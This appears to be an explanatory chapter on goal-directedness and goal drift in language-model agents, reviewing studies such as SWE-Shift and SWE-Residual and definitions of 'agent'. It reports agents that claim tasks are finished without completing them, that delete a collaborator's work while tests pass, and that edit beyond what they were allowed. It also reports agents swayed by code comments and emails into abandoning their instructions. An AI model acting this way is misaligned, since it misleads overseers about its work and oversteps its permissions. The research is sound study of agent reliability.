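The researchers gave eight models simulated blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. Each height measurement was typically off by a tenth of the block's height, but the models could repeat measurements any number of times. For a 10-centimetre block, one measurement is typically off by about 1 centimetre, while the average of 25 is off by only about 0.2 centimetres. The researchers first tested each ability separately, then used the results to calculate how well each model should do on a task that combined them.

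Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once and wrote that it should probably measure again, but didn't. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness on at least some tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest, and their scores were too uncertain to be sure that they fell short at all.

One task directly tested recovery from disturbances. The models had to build two towers of similar height while 20% of their actions changed at random and 20% of the replies they received included an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored very highly, but not perfectly. Telling a model to "really go for it" improved its results somewhat, but not to the level its abilities allowed.

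The researchers tested these models in March and April 2025, so the scores are out of date. The method also has a weakness that testing newer models would not fix. Companies may train models to finish quickly and give short answers, so a model that stops measuring early may be balancing the assigned goal against another one. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and claim to measure only how far a model pursues the goal in its instruction.

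*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) tested whether an object that merely resembles a goal would distract a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, as it moved through a grid towards a marked square. Rotating or reflecting the grid made no significant difference to its performance. When the grid contained a key but no door, the model still reached the square in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the useless key in 17%. Of the moves that took it off the best route, 75% were towards the key. The model navigated towards the square, but things that usually matter in such games also influenced its route.

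### Drifting away from an instruction

Each step of a long task adds text, so the instruction becomes a smaller part of the model's input. In *Technical Report*, Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025) used a simulated investment fund to test whether agents gradually depart from their instructions, which is called goal drift. They instructed the agent to maximize profits or to minimize emissions, while emails and news articles pushed it towards the opposite goal. If an agent put 80% of its budget into shares that fit its instruction without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.2.

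The four models, all from 2024, drifted from both goals. With a simple instruction, their scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 when the goal was profit, and from 0.25 to 0.37 when it was low emissions. Telling the agent that this was its "one and only goal" greatly reduced the drift. In a harder version, the agent was told to pursue the other goal first and then switch back. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of the temporary goal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares in 240 runs, and it kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, the pieces of text that a model processes.

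To test whether length alone caused the drift, the researchers replaced the temporary phase with a single token repeated to the same length. The models mostly drifted less. When they instead replaced the models' earlier replies with random text, drift increased with the number of such replies. This suggests that the models were copying the pattern of earlier replies, although most of the correlations supporting this explanation were not statistically significant.

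*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with models released up to late 2025. Apart from GPT-4o mini, included for comparison, the models showed almost no drift over 30 steps of pressure. The researchers then had each model take over after GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally continued the drift, even though both had kept to the goal when they started from the beginning. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the goal. In the version with a 32-step temporary goal, only GPT-5.1 did so reliably. Most of the others identified the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but didn't sell the old shares.

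In another test, the researchers changed the goal in the instruction from profit to low emissions after 15 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal. The version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that reasons before answering usually switched, as did the GPT and Gemini models. In Flint's terms, changing the instruction doesn't always retarget the system, because the record of earlier actions also influences which goal it pursues.

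Training also influences which goals the system pursues. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents 12 requests in a row and a standing rule in a file that the harness adds to the instruction. In one experiment, the rule told the agent to save time by skipping a security check, while the code contained comments in favour of the check. GPT-5 mini followed the rule in all ten runs at the start but broke it in all ten by the ninth request. When the rule favoured security and the comments favoured speed, it drifted little from the rule. The other two models, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, rarely broke either rule.

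GPT-5 mini may not have been doing anything wrong. Some comments in these experiments imitated warnings from security reviewers and legal departments, and a human programmer who read them might also have stopped following the original rule. The results still show that text in the environment can change what the system steers towards, and more easily when training has already favoured the alternative.

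Drift remains an open problem in late 2026. According to *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), most current systems try to prevent it by planning first and checking the result before finishing. However, an agent may not follow its plan, and a final check may find the problem only after a lot of wasted work. The paper's method instead trains a second agent to watch the first and correct it as it works. This supervisor gives the system another source of corrections outside the original model.

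### When the task changes partway through

*SWE-Shift* (Huang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark that tests situations much like the one in which a colleague overwrites the pricing file. It lets a coding agent work for a while, saves everything, and continues from that point twice, once undisturbed and once with a relevant change, such as to the code, a tool or the goal. The benchmark has 120 scenarios, each with nine possible moments for the change. All 17 systems tested succeeded less often when something changed.

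| System | Success without a change | Success with a change | Undisturbed successes that also survived the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 30.20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 26.02% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% | 26.54% |
| Kimi K3 | 31.41% | 12.09% | 25.12% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 20.50% | 7.97% | 34.63% |

The system that did best on the undisturbed tasks also did best after a change, but Kimi K2.6, which had fewer successes to begin with, kept a larger share of them. When a user had edited the code, Kimi K3 succeeded in both continuations 63.5% of the time, but no system ever succeeded in both when a tool or its permissions had changed or when the agent's information had gone out of date.

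In one run, the agent made the mistake that was avoided in the coupon example. A collaborator added a feature to the web framework Django while the agent was working. The agent used the feature at first, then deleted it while fixing the original fault. All 39 original tests passed, so the run would have counted as a success if passing them had been the only target.

The drop after a change is partly due to a harder task, since success could also require preserving new work, recovering from a fault and checking up-to-date information. In another run, the code passed its original tests, but the agent had edited more than it was allowed to and had not checked the current information again after its last edit. The requirement to check again concerns what the agent did along the way, whereas Flint's target sets contain states. A system could therefore fail the benchmark and still reach the target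 set that an observer using Flint's definition would choose.

The harness also affects performance on the benchmark. For five of the systems, the researchers first added a notice that something had changed, then added an updated description of the current state, and finally removed the conversation from before the change. Together, these steps raised the rate of success in both continuations by 6 to 9 percentage points without altering the model, but no system got above 18%. Removing the old conversation usually helped most, which fits the evidence that models copy their own earlier behaviour. Giving the agents more text to work with helped at first, but made little difference beyond four million tokens.

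### Starting from unfinished work

Flint's basin of attraction concerns both where a system can start and what can happen to it later. In *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave agents the same requests starting either from the original code or from code that an earlier agent had left and reported as finished, although it still failed some hidden tests. The new agents received no warning of this. On the DeepSWE coding tasks, all five models used the same simple harness, so differences between them come from the models.

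The agents reached the target less often when they started from the half-finished code, even though that code usually looked much closer to the target and the median example already passed 98.4% of the hidden tests. The success rate fell from 72.2% to 20.0% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, from 65.6% to 33.5% for GPT-6 Sol, and from 51.1% to 30.6% for Qwen 3.8 Flash.

The models could do most of the missing work when they started from the original code, passing between 73% and 88% of the tests that the earlier agent had failed. They passed between 14% and 48% when they started from that agent's unfinished code. No agent discarded the inherited work and started again. In one run, Gemini 3.8 Flash inspected the code, ran the package's own tests, which passed, and reported success after 43 steps without changing a file. Li and colleagues call this acceptance bias, meaning that an agent lets the inherited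 work define what remains to be done.

The square-root program has a similar weakness, since it stops immediately if its estimate starts at 0. The coding agents stopped when the checks available to them passed, but those checks could pass even when the work only looked finished. Unlike the agent in the coupon example, these agents couldn't run the test that defined success, so they had to compare the code with the original request themselves.

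Together, the experiments suggest that a model and harness can be a strong optimizing system for one task and a weak one for a very similar task. GPT-6 Astra is far more capable than the models of early 2025, but it still failed most tasks after a change. We learn more from such results about the range of disturbances that a particular combination of model and harness can handle than about the model alone.

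### What should the word "agent" mean?

Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, quotes two researchers who warned in 1995 that "agent" might become a "noise term", and argues that language models have made the confusion worse. LangChain, a company that makes tools for building agents, defines an agent as a system that uses a language model to decide which step an application takes next. Anthropic's definition requires the model to direct its own process and use of tools. A program in which a model sorts each email into "refund" or "complaint", and fixed code does the rest, seems to meet LangChain's definition but not Anthropic's.

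Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. It must have a lasting and measurable effect on its environment. It must pursue goals through several steps of planning and action, adapting them to circumstances. It must also keep track of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. Systems that meet all three can differ in degree, both in how sophisticated their interaction with the environment is and in their learning, autonomy, goals and coherence over time.

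In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) contrasts an agent with an operating system's process, which is a running program. He writes that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". An agent has four parts: a goal, a memory, an interface to its environment, and a policy generator, which works out what to do while the system is running. A Kubernetes controller has a goal but no policy generator, because a programmer decided beforehand how it should respond to each difference between the desired and actual states.

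The table compares these proposals with Shah's definition. In the fixed workflow, a model reads the amount on each invoice and ordinary code enters it in a ledger. Bent and Foster discuss chatbots or models without memory, but the verdicts on the workflow and the coding loop are inferences, as are those under Shah's test.

| System | Bent | Foster | Shah's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot with no memory | Not an agent | Not an agent | Passes if a user acts on its answers |
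| Fixed workflow that uses a model | Probably not an agent | Not an agent | Passes if a scheduler repeats it |
| Coding loop with tools and memory | Agent | Agent | Passes |

The two recent definitions exclude much that passes Shah's test, and both apply to the system as a whole. The memory they require is usually stored in files and the saved conversation, and the harness provides the means of acting. A company can therefore turn a chatbot into an agent by adding ordinary software around the same model. The EU's definition of an AI system, which depends on inference, could cover all three rows because each contains a language model.

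Foster's distinction between carrying out a policy and generating one is less sharp than it sounds. As he acknowledges, a trained model is also a fixed function while it runs, so in the mathematical sense its policy exists before anyone gives it a task. He also notes that a spacecraft program was making its own plans 25 years ago. He considers it new that nobody has to give the system a complete description of what its actions will do. In the coupon example, nobody listed the possible faults in the pricing file or wrote a rule for a colleague who overwrites it. He describes a continuum from fixed procedures to open-ended generation, and where agents begin on it is partly a matter of judgement.

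He also asks which observations should be allowed to change an agent's goal. A thermostat's dial and thermometer are separate, so a reading of 25 degrees can't become an instruction to heat the room to 25. A language model receives both its instruction and its observations as text, and nothing in its structure reliably keeps them apart. The comments that led GPT-5 mini to break its rule were observations of the code, but it responded to them as if they were instructions.

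Neither definition requires an agent to succeed. A coding loop that chooses its own steps but never finishes a task could still be an agent, though a bad one. Shah's definition would exclude that loop unless it could reach an interesting target in some other environment.
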